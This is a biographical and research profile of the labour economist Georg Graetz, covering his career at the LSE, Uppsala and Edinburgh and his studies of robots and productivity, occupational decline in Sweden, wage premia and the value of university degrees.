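# Georg Graetz: the career and research of a labour economist

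## Who is Georg Graetz, and where has he trained and worked?

Georg Graetz is a German labour economist who studies how new technology changes people's jobs and pay, and the effects of education. Since August 2025 he has been Reader in the School of Economics at the University of Edinburgh. A reader ranks just below a full professor in the older British system, and Graetz (2025) gives "Associate Professor" as the equivalent in his CV. Before joining Edinburgh, he spent almost eleven years at Uppsala University in Sweden. His best-known paper is *Robots at Work*, a study of industrial robots and productivity that he wrote with Guy Michaels of the London School of Economics (LSE) and published in 2018.

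Graetz works at the University of Edinburgh, but sources differ on whether he has left Uppsala for good. His CV and IZA, an international network of labour economists, both list him as an associate professor at Uppsala "on leave", while Edinburgh's page *Dr Georg Graetz* describes the Uppsala post as a past position. The two accounts are compatible, since an academic on leave keeps a post without working in it.

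### The London School of Economics

Graetz earned all his degrees at the LSE. He completed a BSc in Econometrics and Mathematical Economics in 2009, with first-class honours and a departmental prize. (Econometrics is the statistics that economists use to measure how one thing affects another.) He then earned an MRes, the research master's degree that begins the LSE's doctoral programme, in 2011 and a PhD in 2014. The Economic and Social Research Council, Britain's public funder of social science, gave him a studentship from 2009 to 2013, and the Royal Economic Society gave him a junior fellowship for 2013–14.

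RePEc, a bibliographic database maintained by economists, lists Francesco Caselli and Guy Michaels as Graetz's doctoral advisers. Both had worked on technology and inequality. In 1999 Caselli had published a model in which a new technology can raise or lower the relative pay of skilled workers, depending on how much learning it requires. Michaels was studying job polarisation, the growth of employment in low-paid and high-paid jobs relative to middle-paid ones. The LSE Department of Economics' *2013/14 Economics Review* (2014) lists among the year's publications his paper with Ashwini Natraj and John Van Reenen on whether computers and communications technology had polarised the demand for skill in eleven countries.

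The LSE repository entry *Graetz, Georg* lists his thesis as *Essays in labor economics*. His adviser, Michaels (2006), had used the same title for his own doctorate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Michaels's advisers there were Daron Acemoglu, a leading theorist of technology and wages, and Joshua Angrist, who did much to establish the methods economists use to separate cause from correlation without running an experiment. Graetz's later work applies those methods to technology and wages. The resemblance to the work of his adviser's advisers is clear, but it is weak evidence that they influenced him.

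Graetz was also affiliated with the Centre for Economic Performance (CEP), an LSE research centre that works on productivity, pay, education and related subjects. In January 2013 the economics department and its research centres moved into one building for the first time (LSE Department of Economics, *Economics Review of 2012/13*, 2013). That August Graetz and a fellow student, Andy Feng, gave both the LSE and the CEP as their address on a draft paper, *Rise of the Machines* (Feng and Graetz, 2013), which sets out a model of which tasks firms hand over to machines. They thanked both of Graetz's advisers for comments, along with Van Reenen, who then directed the centre, and the labour economist Alan Manning. They also thanked Michael Böhm, another LSE doctoral student, with whom Graetz was writing papers a decade later.

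Graetz worked closely with Feng. Two of the three essays in Feng's thesis, *Essays on human capital* (2013), which Van Reenen supervised, match papers that Feng and Graetz published together. One presents the automation model, and the other studies how much a better class of degree is worth to British graduates.

### Uppsala and Edinburgh

Graetz joined Uppsala straight after his PhD, as assistant professor in September 2014, and became associate professor in April 2020. He taught macroeconomics and labour economics there to students from second-year undergraduates to doctoral candidates. In 2021 the university made him docent, which is a title rather than a job. Swedish universities grant it to researchers who have shown, well beyond the doctorate, that they can do independent research and teach. It resembles the German *Habilitation*, and faculties often expect a doctoral student's main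 supervisor to have it.

Sweden also offered register data that few countries can match, government records that follow every resident over time. Graetz's studies of individual workers and students are based on these data. While at Uppsala, he visited the CEP in the summer of 2015, the Vancouver School of Economics in 2017 and 2018, and the Munich and Dresden offices of the ifo Institute, a German economic research institute, in 2017. He spent the spring of 2023 at Stockholm University and March to July 2024 at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. He moved to Edinburgh a year later.

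### Affiliations

Besides a university post, an academic economist usually belongs to several research networks. Membership brings invitations to workshops, some access to grants and, most importantly, a place to issue discussion papers, the versions that economists circulate before a journal accepts them. It rarely comes with a salary or an office. *Robots at Work* came out as a CEP discussion paper in 2015, three years before the journal version. A paper can also appear in several series. For example, CESifo, IZA and the CEP each issued Graetz (2020), *Labor Demand in the Past, Present, and Future*.

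Graetz has kept his tie to the CEP since his student days. He has been an associate since 2014, and the centre published eight of his discussion papers between 2013 and 2023. Graetz and Michaels (2017) summarised one of their joint studies in *In brief... Is technology to blame for jobless recoveries?*, an article in *CentrePiece*, the centre's magazine for readers outside the profession.

IZA, the Institute of Labor Economics, has changed more than any other body on his list. The Deutsche Post Foundation set it up in Bonn in 1998. IZA counts more than 2,000 fellows and affiliates around the world and describes its discussion paper series as the largest in the field. Graetz joined in January 2014 as a Research Affiliate, the rank for younger economists, became a Visiting Research Fellow in August 2021 and has been a Research Fellow since February 2023. (His CV still has the 2014 rank.)

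In a letter to members dated 20 August 2025, IZA (2025) announced that the Bonn institute would close at the end of the year and that the network would move to the Luxembourg Institute of Socio-Economic Research (LISER) on 1 January 2026. LISER is a public research institute with about 200 staff. The discussion papers continue there, and LISER says the summer school, workshops and visiting fellowships do too. LISER has scheduled the first conference under the joint name for 10 and 11 December 2026 in Luxembourg. Graetz remains a fellow of the network.

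Two of Graetz's affiliations are in Uppsala. He has been an affiliated researcher since 2019 at the Institute for Evaluation of Labour Market and Education Policy, known by its Swedish initials, IFAU. It is a government research institute that studies whether policies on work, schooling and social insurance achieve their aims. IFAU publishes his papers in English and reports on the same research in Swedish, such as *Yrken som försvinner* ("Occupations that disappear") in 2019. The Uppsala Center for Labor Studies, which he joined in 2015, brings together the university's labour economists and holds a regular workshop.

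Since 2017, Graetz has been a member of CESifo, a worldwide network based in Munich and run jointly by the University of Munich and the ifo Institute. He presented at its conference on the economics of education every year from 2018 to 2020. His newest affiliation is with RFBerlin, an institute funded by the Danish ROCKWOOL Foundation that researches the economy and the future of work. According to RFBerlin's profile *Georg Graetz*, he became a Research Fellow in November 2025, and in June 2026 the institute issued *Understanding occupational wage growth*, which he wrote with Adrian Adermon, Simon Ek and Yaroslav Yakymovych.

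### Coauthors, grants and editing

Graetz has published a few papers alone, but most of his work is with coauthors. Michaels and Feng are coauthors from his years at LSE. In Uppsala he has worked mainly with the senior labour economists Per-Anders Edin, Oskar Nordström Skans, Lena Hensvik and Peter Fredriksson. With Nordström Skans and Björn Öckert he studied how students respond to a better score on the Swedish university entrance test. Hensvik and Fredriksson were among his coauthors on a 2023 policy report about the Swedish labour market.

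*Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline* (2023), a study of Swedish workers whose occupations shrank, brought together Graetz's collaborators from the LSE and Uppsala. Michaels and Tiernan Evans came from the LSE, where Evans later completed a doctorate with the thesis *Essays in labour economics* (2025). Edin and Sofia Hernnäs came from Uppsala.

Graetz lists Hernnäs, Ek and Yakymovych as the three doctoral students he has supervised, and he has coauthored work with all of them. Hernnäs went first to the Stockholm School of Economics and then to the Hanken School of Economics in Finland. Ek started at the Swedish Public Employment Service and moved to IFAU, and Yakymovych went to Uppsala's Institute for Housing and Urban Research.

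A German group formed around a 2020 grant from IZA, which awarded Graetz, Terry Gregory and Florian Lehmer €91,125 for a two-year project. By 2025 the three had written a paper with Böhm, Melanie Arntz and Cäcilia vom Baur on how firms adopt technology in a crisis.

The larger sums have come from Sweden. Forte, the state research council for health, working life and welfare, gave Graetz 3.43 million kronor as lead applicant for 2018–20, then 17.94 million to a team that includes him and Fredriksson for 2021–26. Handelsbanken, a Swedish bank, gave him 2 million kronor as lead applicant for 2024–27. He also held a fellowship from the European Commission's economics department in 2018–19.

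In 2019–20 he guest-edited a special issue of *Labour Economics* on technology and the labour market. He had already refereed for the journal, which gave him certificates for the quality of his reviewing in 2016 and 2017.

### Labour economics and its methods

Labour economists study how workers and employers find each other, what determines pay, and who gains or loses when demand for labour changes. They also study education because they treat it as an investment in human capital, the knowledge and skills that make a person productive at work.

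"Productivity" itself has two meanings. Labour productivity is output per hour worked, with output measured as value added: what a firm or industry sells, less the materials and services it buys in. Total factor productivity is the part of output that the measured amounts of labour and capital do not explain. Its growth is what remains after a subtraction:

growth of total factor productivity = growth of output − α × growth of capital − (1 − α) × growth of labour

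Here α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. Suppose an industry buys enough machines to increase its capital by 9 per cent, keeps its hours of work the same, and produces 5 per cent more. Its labour productivity has risen by 5 per cent. If α is one third, the extra machines account for 3 percentage points of that increase, and total factor productivity has risen by 2 per cent.

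Such changes are easier to measure than to explain. An industry with booming sales may buy robots and hire people at the same time, and a simple comparison would make it look as if the robots caused the hiring. Economists can seldom use experiments to find the cause, because robots and university degrees are not assigned at random. Graetz relies mostly on two substitutes for experiments.

An instrumental variable is a factor that shifts the supposed cause but affects the outcome only through it. In the simplest case, the researcher divides how much the outcome moves with the instrument by how much the supposed cause moves with it. Feng, for example, used the distance from more than 6,000 factories to universities as an instrument for the share of graduates among the factories' workers, and found that a larger share improved management.

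The analysis assumes that distance to a university affects management only through the workforce. This could be wrong, because universities tend to be in prosperous cities, which might have better managers anyway. Feng therefore repeated the analysis using distance to world heritage sites, which should have no such effect on the workforce. This check can make the assumption more believable but cannot prove it.

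Regression discontinuity compares people just above and just below a cut-off, who are otherwise alike. Feng and Graetz used it to compare British graduates whose marks barely earned them a higher class of degree with graduates who barely missed it. The method works only if people can't precisely control which side of the cut-off they land on. It also estimates the effect only for people near the cut-off, and a first-class degree may affect a borderline student differently from a brilliant one.

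Graetz has studied this method as well as used it. In 2021 he published a paper on how to interpret the wage effects of diplomas estimated from such comparisons, and he has a project with Mattias Nordin on scores that come in steps. When scores are whole marks out of a hundred, for example, the nearest people below the cut-off are a full mark away, so the researcher has to make some assumption about what happens in the gap.

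## What has his research on automation found?

Graetz started with a theory of automation and then measured what industrial robots had done to productivity, pay and employment.

### Which tasks do firms automate?

In *Rise of the Machines*, Graetz and Feng model every task as having two separate properties. Its engineering complexity is how hard it is to build a machine that can do it, and its training requirement is how long a person takes to learn it. Tasks are often high in one and low in the other. Bookkeeping relies on arithmetic, which takes people years to master but is easy for machines. Waiting tables takes little training, but it relies on sight, movement and conversation, which are very hard to engineer.

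The roboticist Hans Moravec had pointed out this mismatch in 1988. Feng and Graetz brought it into economics by assuming that a more complex task always needs a more expensive machine, but doesn't always need a better-trained worker. Even a very complex task takes no training when people can rely on abilities they are born with, such as walking and recognising objects.

Firms then compare the cost of a machine with the cost of a worker. Suppose two tasks are equally complex, and a machine for either one costs 18 an hour (all numbers here are invented). The first task needs no training, so the firm can hire somebody for 15 an hour. The second needs a trained worker, who costs 25. Automating the first task would cost the firm an extra 3 an hour, while automating the second would save it 7, so the firm automates only the second. If machines cost 30 an hour, it would automate neither task, and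 if they cost 14, it would automate both. As machines get cheaper, firms therefore first automate the task that needs training, although both are equally hard for a machine.

In the model, job polarisation follows from how workers sort themselves into jobs, mainly by their ability to learn. Slow learners take jobs that need little or no training, such as preparing fast food. Fast learners become lawyers and researchers, and people in between become clerks and production workers. When machines get cheaper, low pay protects the jobs at the bottom, and the complexity of the work protects those at the top. Clerks and production workers have neither protection. As they lose their jobs they move up or down, so employment grows at both ends, and wages grow slowest in the middle.

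Feng extended the analysis in his thesis, *Essays on human capital*. If machines keep getting cheaper, only the most skilled workers' pay continues to rise relative to other workers' pay, and a growing share of the workforce does jobs that need little or no training.

The usual approach at the time came from a 2003 paper by David Autor, Frank Levy and Richard Murnane. It divided work into routine tasks, which follow explicit rules and which machines can do, and non-routine tasks, which they can't. Feng and Graetz objected that the boundary kept moving, since machines were becoming able to drive cars and do parts of legal research. They also objected that the approach didn't explain why restaurants still employed people to prepare fast food. The work involves a few simple steps in a controlled setting, and machines for it existed, yet manufacturers were automating assembly work that was arguably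 more complex. In Feng and Graetz's model, fast-food workers need so little training that replacing them with machines isn't worth the cost.

To test the model, Feng and Graetz compared American occupations in 1971 and 2008, measuring training by the time a typical worker takes to become proficient. Occupations that needed intermediate amounts of training lost employment share, as the model predicts. Training requirements within those occupations also fell on average, but stayed about the same in occupations that had needed very little training or a great deal.

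Online retailers' warehouses show how this can happen. Workers used to need some training to store thousands of items so that somebody could find them again. Now software decides where items go and sends instructions to a hand-held device, and the workers walk, carry and pack. Across the economy, employment and wages grew more slowly in the occupations where training requirements fell most.

In *Training Requirements, Automation, and Job Polarisation*, published seven years after its first draft, Feng and Graetz (2020) report that training requirements and a measure of engineering complexity account for much of the job polarisation in the United States from 1980 to 2008. This fits the model well, but it doesn't prove that automation was the cause. Firms can also move mid-level work abroad, for example, which would reduce mid-level employment in much the same way.

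### What did robots do to productivity and jobs?

Feng also pointed Graetz and Michaels to the database behind their best-known paper. In it, the International Federation of Robotics records how many industrial robots each industry in each country receives every year. The federation counts only machines that are automatically controlled, reprogrammable, able to serve several purposes and programmable in at least three axes of movement.

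In *Robots at Work*, Graetz and Michaels (2018) used these figures to study industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. They estimated the stock of robots from yearly deliveries and divided it by hours worked to get robot density. In the first version of the paper, Graetz and Michaels (2015) calculated that average density rose from 0.58 to 1.48 robots per million hours. The increases were especially large in Germany, Denmark and Italy, and among makers of vehicles, chemicals and metals. In six large economies, the price of a robot of a given quality fell by about four fifths between 1990 and 2005.

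The basic calculation compares industries that added many robots with industries that added few:

change in outcome = β₁ + β₂ × rank of the change in robot density + β₃ × controls + error

The outcome might be the logarithm of labour productivity or of hours worked. Graetz and Michaels used the rank of the increase in robot density, from smallest to largest, because the raw increases are extremely uneven. The controls account for differences between countries, for wages and capital at the start, and for investment in computers and other equipment. β₂ is the estimated effect of robots.

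Graetz and Michaels also used two instrumental variables for robot adoption. The first is the share of each industry's hours in 1980 that went to occupations robots could later replace, at least in part. They identified these occupations by matching the federation's list of what robots do, such as welding and assembling, to the titles of American occupations in 1980. The second is the extent to which an industry's work in 1980 involved reaching and handling, which are typical robot movements.

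Robots were still rare in 1980, so later robot purchases can't have influenced either measure. But each measure gives an industry the same value in every country, so the analysis can't separate the effect of robots from other trends that affected, say, car making everywhere.

Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5 per cent over the 14 years. Labour productivity in these countries grew by about 2 per cent a year, so robots would account for a little under a fifth of that growth. Steam power added a similar 0.35 points a year in Britain, but over 60 years, from 1850 to 1910. The robot figure is at the low end of their estimates. It comes from a simpler comparison that allows each industry and each country its own trend, and doesn't depend on the instruments.

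Total factor productivity rose too, and the prices of the industries' products fell, which suggests that customers received part of the gain. Average wages rose. According to the abstract in LSE's research repository, robots "did not significantly reduce total employment", but they did reduce low-skilled workers' share of it.

Productivity can rise this much without a fall in employment because cheaper robots have two opposing effects. They lead firms to replace workers with robots, but they also make the product cheaper, so customers buy more of it. Graetz and Michaels model these effects with two elasticities. When relative prices change, σ measures how readily firms switch between workers and robots, and ε measures how readily customers switch between products. If ε is larger than σ, an industry that adopts robots employs more labour, and if it is smaller, the industry employs less. The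 value of ε depends on the alternatives, since buyers can easily switch from a German car to an American one but can hardly replace a car with a building.

The paper changed between 2015 and 2018. The first version used only the instrument based on replaceable occupations. It reported some evidence that robots reduced the hours of both low-skilled and middle-skilled workers, whereas the published abstract mentions only the low-skilled. The fall in prices later became one of the main results. The productivity estimate barely changed. The 2015 version estimated that robots added 0.36 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth and 0.37 to the growth of the whole economy.

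### How well have the robot results held up?

The most direct challenge came from Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), three economists in Vienna. In *Robots at Work?*, they reran the analysis with code that Graetz and Michaels had shared, and objected to the choice of industries. The original sample includes farming, construction, education and utilities, which had almost no robots in either 1993 or 2007. Much of the evidence therefore came from comparing factories with schools and building sites, which differ from factories in many other ways. For example, manufacturers, unlike schools, face competition from all over the world.

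Ranking the industries made this worse, because a move from the 5th percentile of robot adoption to the 50th counted the same as a move from the 50th to the 95th. The first was an increase of only 0.087 robots per million hours, while the second was an increase of 7.8.

In their first draft, from February 2021, Bekhtiar and colleagues reported that the original results "collapse" when the sample contains only manufacturing, though the productivity effects returned once they accounted for the age of the workforce. They also found no significant effects of robots between 2008 and 2015. They were more moderate in a substantial revision that December, in which they compared the full sample with manufacturing and mining alone and accounted for trade as well as the age and sex of the workforce. The table shows their results for manufacturing and mining beside the original ones.

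| Outcome, 1993–2007 | Original study, all industries | Critics' revision, manufacturing and mining only |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of robots to labour productivity by 2007 | about 5.1% | about 3.5% |
| Total factor productivity | rose | rose, but by less |
| Product prices | fell | no significant change |
| Total employment or hours | no significant fall | no significant change |
| Average wages | rose | fell |
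| Low-skilled workers' share | fell | no significant change |

The estimated response of labour productivity to robots was half as large in the smaller sample, but robots' contribution to the whole economy fell only by about a third, to around 0.25 percentage points a year. The main finding therefore holds, though it is smaller, and the estimate for labour productivity is statistically significant only after the critics control for the age of the workforce. They had no age data for Denmark, France, Ireland or Sweden, and had to drop those countries.

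The revision dropped the claim about later years. The financial crisis had probably distorted the figures for 2008 and 2009, so the critics looked at 2010 to 2015 instead. The estimated effects on productivity were slightly larger than before but too imprecise to distinguish from zero, and the critics called the results "inconclusive".

Their objection to one of the instruments, which measures how much reaching and handling an industry did in 1980, is harder to answer. The instrument works only if more reaching and handling never means fewer robots. Across all industries, those with more of it did adopt more robots later, but within manufacturing they adopted fewer. Within manufacturing, the instrument therefore gives a negative estimate of robots' effect on productivity, though the estimate is not statistically significant. Bekhtiar and colleagues advise caution in using this instrument.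 The instrument based on replaceable occupations passes the same check, and the 0.36 figure uses neither instrument.

The results for workers are much less certain than those for productivity. Hours worked in manufacturing and mining fell by about 16 per cent over the period, but if anything they fell less where robot use grew more. This is some evidence against the idea that robots destroy jobs in industries that adopt them, though it doesn't show whether those industries took business from competitors elsewhere. The wage result reverses, and the losses are concentrated among middle-skilled workers. In 2015 Graetz and Michaels had concluded that robots, unlike computers, do not polarise the labour market. The critics' results suggest that they might, which would fit the model Graetz had built with Feng, but several of the estimates are too imprecise to settle the question.

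By the time Bekhtiar and colleagues published their paper in the *Journal of Applied Econometrics* in 2024, other economists had moved from studying whole industries to studying towns, firms and individual workers, which let them track jobs that disappear in one place and reappear in another. Their findings vary with the place and the level of detail. In the United States, Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo found that robots reduced employment and wages in the areas most exposed to them. A German study by Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that new service jobs fully offset the jobs lost in manufacturing. It also found that workers who stayed with their firms gained, while those who had to move typically lost earnings.

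The question was still open in 2026, and AI-guided robots had made it more pressing. In *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*, Marciniak (2026) expects such robots to reduce employment in some occupations and create new tasks in others, and expects the outcome to depend heavily on policy and institutions. That work is a broad survey and offers no new measurements. Graetz, Michaels and their critics used data that end in 2015 at the latest, so their estimates describe an earlier generation of machines.

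### Do firms automate in recessions?

Graetz has also studied when firms adopt technology. After the American recessions of the early 1990s, 2001 and 2008–09, output recovered but employment lagged. One explanation was that firms use recessions to replace middle-skilled workers with machines, and these workers then take a long time to find other kinds of jobs.

In a 2017 paper, Graetz and Michaels reasoned that if technology had caused jobless recoveries in the United States, other rich countries should have had them too, because their firms were adopting the same machines. They examined recoveries from 71 recessions in 17 countries between 1970 and 2011, using data on 28 industries. Output recovered more slowly after the recent recessions, but employment did not. Nor did employment recover more slowly in industries with a lot of routine work or greater exposure to robots. They concluded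 that technology was not causing jobless recoveries outside the United States. This makes technology a less likely explanation for the American recoveries, but doesn't rule it out, since machines might have different effects in a country where firms can dismiss workers more easily.

In *Firm-Level Technology Adoption in Times of Crisis*, Arntz, Böhm, Graetz and colleagues (2025) studied how the Covid-19 pandemic affected the spread of the newest technologies among German firms. They designed a survey asking firms what they had invested in, when, and whether the pandemic was a reason, and linked the answers to administrative records on the firms and their workers.

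After the pandemic began, the technologies that firms adopted were increasingly ones that made remote work possible, and they softened the loss of jobs. But overall investment in the newest technologies fell sharply, leaving a shortfall equal to 1.4 years of investment at the pre-pandemic pace, even though firms had unusually good reasons to experiment. If other downturns have the same effect, recessions delay automation and some of the productivity growth it brings.

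## What has he learned from the records of individual workers and students?

Graetz has used records of individuals to study workers in shrinking occupations, the pay that different occupations offer, and the value of degrees and grades. These records can show what happens to a particular typist or welder when there is less work to do, which studies of industries can't.

### What happens to workers whose occupation shrinks?

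Graetz and four co-authors measured how much Swedish workers lost over their careers when demand for their occupation fell (Edin, Evans and colleagues, 2022). The *Economic Journal* published the study, *Individual Consequences of Occupational Decline*, in 2023.

The study needed to compare workers who were otherwise alike, and to use declines that few people had expected. Comparing typists' pay with everybody else's would not answer the question, because people with few options may be more likely to enter a declining occupation, and people who see a decline coming may avoid it.

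To find unexpected declines, Edin and colleagues used the *Occupational Outlook Handbook*, a careers guide from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The 1986–87 edition covers 401 occupations and forecasts employment in each, on a scale from "declining" to "increasing faster than average". They used the 2018–19 edition to see how employment had changed, and counted an occupation as declining if its American employment had fallen by more than 25 per cent, as it had for typists, telephone operators, welders and butchers.

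Suppose the forecasters gave two occupations the same outlook in 1986, but one then halved while the other grew. People working in them in 1985 probably didn't foresee the difference either, so comparing the two groups comes closer to an experiment. This assumes that workers knew no more than the forecasters. Because the forecasts were American, the analysis also allows for how employment in each occupation had changed in Sweden since 1960.

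American data were useful even for studying Swedish workers because they separate typists, whose numbers fell, from secretaries, whose numbers grew, while the Swedish categories available after 1990 are much coarser. Using American data also reduces the risk that changes in Swedish workers' earnings affect the measure of decline. The same occupations tended to shrink in both countries. By 2013, employment in the declining Swedish occupations was roughly 20 to 33 per cent lower than if they had grown as fast as comparable occupations.

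Swedish register data then made it possible to compare similar workers. The main sample has 877,324 people who were 25 to 36 years old and employed in 1985, and the records follow them until 2013. The basic calculation is:

total earnings, 1986–2013 = β × declining + γ × worker's characteristics + δ × occupation's characteristics + error

"Declining" equals 1 for people whose 1985 occupation later declined and 0 for everyone else, so β is the difference in earnings between workers in the two groups who are similar in characteristics such as sex, age, education, county and pay in 1985.

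Such a comparison can still miss differences in ability. Sweden's military enlistment records help researchers check for these because they include men's cognitive test scores and assessments of their psychological traits. Men in declining occupations scored 0.20 to 0.24 standard deviations lower, but the gap nearly disappeared once the analysis accounted for education, pay and the other characteristics. Differences in their parents' education and earnings also nearly disappeared.

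The table shows the estimated effects of occupational decline. The right-hand column also accounts for the forecasts and compares workers in similar occupations and industries.

| Outcome | Similar workers | Similar workers, occupations and industries |
|---|---|---|
| Total earnings, 1986–2013 | 5% lower | 2% lower |
| Time in employment, 1986–2013 | about 6 months less | about 2 months less |
| Chance of working in the 1985 occupation in 2013 (average: 29%) | 11 percentage points lower | 4.5 percentage points lower |
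| Total earnings of the lowest-earning third in each occupation | 11% lower | 8% lower |

Over 28 years, a loss of 2 to 5 per cent equals about 0.6 to 1.4 years of average pay. Edin and colleagues consider this an upper limit, because workers in other occupations probably gained from the technology that made some occupations shrink. For example, if typists lost 2 per cent and everybody else gained 1 per cent, the gap would be 3 per cent.

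However, the estimates could also be too low, because people who leave a declining occupation may crowd into similar ones and push down pay there. When the researchers left out groups of occupations in which only some had declined, the estimated loss rose to between 3 and 6 per cent. The upper limit is therefore not exact, but the average loss remains modest.

People lost earnings because they worked less and earned less when they did work. If the lost working time would have paid the average wage, it accounts for a little over two fifths of the loss, and lower pay accounts for the rest. People spent about a third of the lost working time in registered unemployment and just under a tenth in government retraining. The data don't show what they did with the remaining time. They may have looked for work without claiming benefits, paid for their own training or stopped looking. Among people who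 were 37 to 48 in 1985, slightly earlier retirement explains about half of the lost time.

Changing occupation seems to have limited workers' earnings losses. When employment in an occupation fell by 10 per cent relative to others, its workers' earnings fell by only about 1 per cent, but their chance of still being in the occupation in 2013 fell by 7 to 10 per cent.

The lowest-earning third of workers in each occupation did much worse. They lost 8 to 11 per cent of their earnings, or about 2.2 to 3.1 years of average pay for that group, and more than a year of employment.

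In Sweden, the lowest earners in declining occupations lost the most, which is not what the simplest economic model predicts. Suppose people can be typists or cashiers, and demand for typists falls. Somebody who types badly but still chose typing must be at least as bad a cashier. If changing jobs is free, the worst typists lose little by switching, because they earned so little as typists. The best typists can lose a lot, since many would only be average cashiers.

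Edin and colleagues can explain this by assuming that finding a new job takes time, and takes longer for people who will be worse at the new job. Good typists who would also make good cashiers then change occupations quickly, while poor typists either stay in a declining occupation or face a long search after losing their jobs. The model also fits the finding that the lowest and highest earners were more likely than those in the middle to leave declining occupations, although the evidence for the highest earners is weaker. In the model, low earners leave because they lose their jobs and high earners leave by choice.

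The study can't show what would happen if demand for labour fell across the whole economy. It compares workers in declining occupations with other workers, so a shock that reduced everybody's pay equally would not appear in the results. The declines it covers were also gradual, which let employers cut staff through retirement and by hiring fewer people. Workers generally lose more in mass layoffs, which are sudden.

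Edin and colleagues warn that rapid progress in machine learning could replace occupations faster and make other jobs harder to find. It could also affect highly skilled professionals, who have invested heavily in their training and whose occupations mostly escaped the earlier declines. The study leaves out young people who would have entered a declining occupation after 1985 but never got the chance.

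Losses may be smaller in Sweden than elsewhere because it spends heavily on helping people find new work. An earlier version of the study found similarly modest average losses in the United States, but those estimates were less precise.

### Why did some occupations' pay grow faster than others'?

Falling demand for an occupation should also reduce its pay, but average pay can hide this because it also depends on who works in the occupation. If employers want more programmers, for example, they'll offer more for the same work. The higher pay then attracts less experienced people, so the average programmer's wage may barely change. Graetz and three co-authors therefore tried to isolate the occupational wage premium, which is the pay attached to an occupation itself after allowing for who works in it, in *Understanding Occupational Wage Growth* (Adermon, Ek and colleagues, 2026).

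They compared the wages of people who stayed in the same occupation from one year to the next. A person's fixed talents can't explain a change in pay, which leaves two main components:

change in log wage = change in the occupation's premium + gain from a year's experience + error

Wage data alone can't separate these components, because people in some occupations learn faster than people in others. The solution is to use the "flat spot", a point late in a career when another year of experience no longer makes a worker more productive. Any wage growth at that point must come from the premium. Adermon and colleagues put the flat spot at 30 years after workers finish their education.

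In 2005–06, for example, the wages of Swedish engineering technicians grew by about 8 per cent at the start of their careers, but by only about 2 per cent after around 30 years' experience. The premium therefore grew by about 2 per cent, and the other 6 or so percentage points of the beginners' wage growth came from experience. The method fits a curve to data on workers at every stage of their careers, which makes it much more precise than looking only at people near the flat spot.

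Adermon and colleagues applied it to 101 occupations from 1996 to 2013. Premia grew faster in occupations where employment grew faster. If one occupation's employment doubled relative to another's, its premium typically grew by about 3 per cent more.

Premia and employment tended to rise together across occupations, which points to demand. If an occupation grows because more people want to do the work, competition for jobs should push its premium down. If it grows because employers want more of the work, they have to raise the premium to attract people. Both probably happened, but employers' demand must have been more important. The relationship is loose, however, and employment growth accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in premium growth.

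Premia also grew faster in occupations that already paid well, which increased inequality. The variance of log wages, a standard measure of inequality, rose by 36 per cent over the period, though from a very low level. If the mix of workers in each occupation had stayed the same, changes in premia would have caused more than a third of that rise. More than half of this effect does not appear in average wages, because the average skill of workers in well-paid occupations fell relative to other occupations.

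The estimated effect of premia on inequality depends heavily on where the flat spot is placed. Moving it from 30 years to 25 doubles the estimate, and moving it to 35 cuts the estimate by about two thirds. When Adermon and colleagues estimated a separate flat spot for each occupation, the result was close to the original, but they had to make a further assumption about how pay changes over a career. The link between premia and employment is less sensitive to such choices.

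### How much is a better class of degree worth?

British universities divide degrees into classes, from First through Upper Second and Lower Second to Third. In *A question of degree*, Feng and Graetz (2017) studied what a better class is worth to LSE graduates. Students typically took nine courses, each marked out of 100. They needed at least four marks of 70 or more for a First, and at least four of 60 or more for an Upper Second. A student whose fourth-highest mark was 70 was therefore much more likely to receive a First than one whose fourth-highest mark was 69.

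Feng and Graetz used this cut-off for a regression discontinuity analysis of graduates' jobs six months after they left. Getting a First rather than an Upper Second raised the chance of working in a high-wage industry by 14 percentage points, wages by 3 per cent and annual salaries by 2 per cent. Getting an Upper Second rather than a Lower Second raised the chance of working in a high-wage industry by 10 percentage points, wages by 7 per cent and annual salaries by 4 per cent.

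In an earlier version of the paper, Feng and Graetz (2015) explain that they didn't observe graduates' hourly wages, so they assigned each graduate the average wage for people of the same sex in the same industry and year. The wage estimates therefore reflect which industries graduates entered and can't show whether a First led to better pay within an industry.

Unusually many students scored exactly 60 or 70, which posed another problem. If students could raise a borderline mark above the cut-off, those just above it might be more determined than those just below. But the same bunching appears in each of students' six highest marks, not just the fourth-highest. Examiners avoided giving a 59 or a 69, and they couldn't know which exam would be decisive. The results also held without the marks at the cut-off.

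### What does the value of a diploma reveal about education?

Economists have two main explanations for why educated people earn more. According to human capital theory, education makes people more productive. According to signalling theory, education may teach nothing useful, but it lets talented people prove their talent because they find studying easier. Some researchers thought they could tell which theory was right by comparing people just above and just below a pass mark. Both groups know about the same amount, so the researchers argued that if the diploma raises pay, it must be a signal.

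In *Human Capital, Signaling, and Employer Learning* (2017), Graetz showed that this doesn't follow. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with a diploma produce 22 an hour on average, people without one produce 18, and the pass mark is 50. An employer who sees only the diploma will pay 22 to somebody who scored 50 and 18 to somebody who scored 49. The gap of 4 reflects the average difference between everybody who passed and everybody who failed. The gap at the cut-off would be the same whether that difference came from what they learned, talent they already had, or both. Graetz admits in a footnote that he and Feng had made the same mistake in the first version of their degree study.

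The gap shows that employers can't fully observe how productive applicants are and that they use the diploma to guess. It can also show how quickly employers learn, because the two workers' pay should converge as employers find out that they are equally good. An American study by Pauline Khoo and Ben Ost found this pattern for graduates with honours, who earned more for two years but not in the third.

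In *Imperfect Signals*, Graetz (2023) considers students' choices when employers can easily see how long somebody studied but have only a rough idea of how much that person learned. Students then have too little reason to learn, because the reward comes late, and too much reason to stay in education to get a visible qualification.

Swedish school-leavers' pay fits this account. Graetz compared people with similar family backgrounds and similar earlier grades, so that differences in their upper-secondary grades would mostly reflect what they had learned in the last three years of school. Better grades made no difference to pay at first, but among experienced workers, grades one standard deviation higher went with about 2 per cent higher pay. Using American data, he estimates that the resulting lack of skills reduces output by up to 22 per cent, but that figure depends on many assumptions about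 how the economy works.

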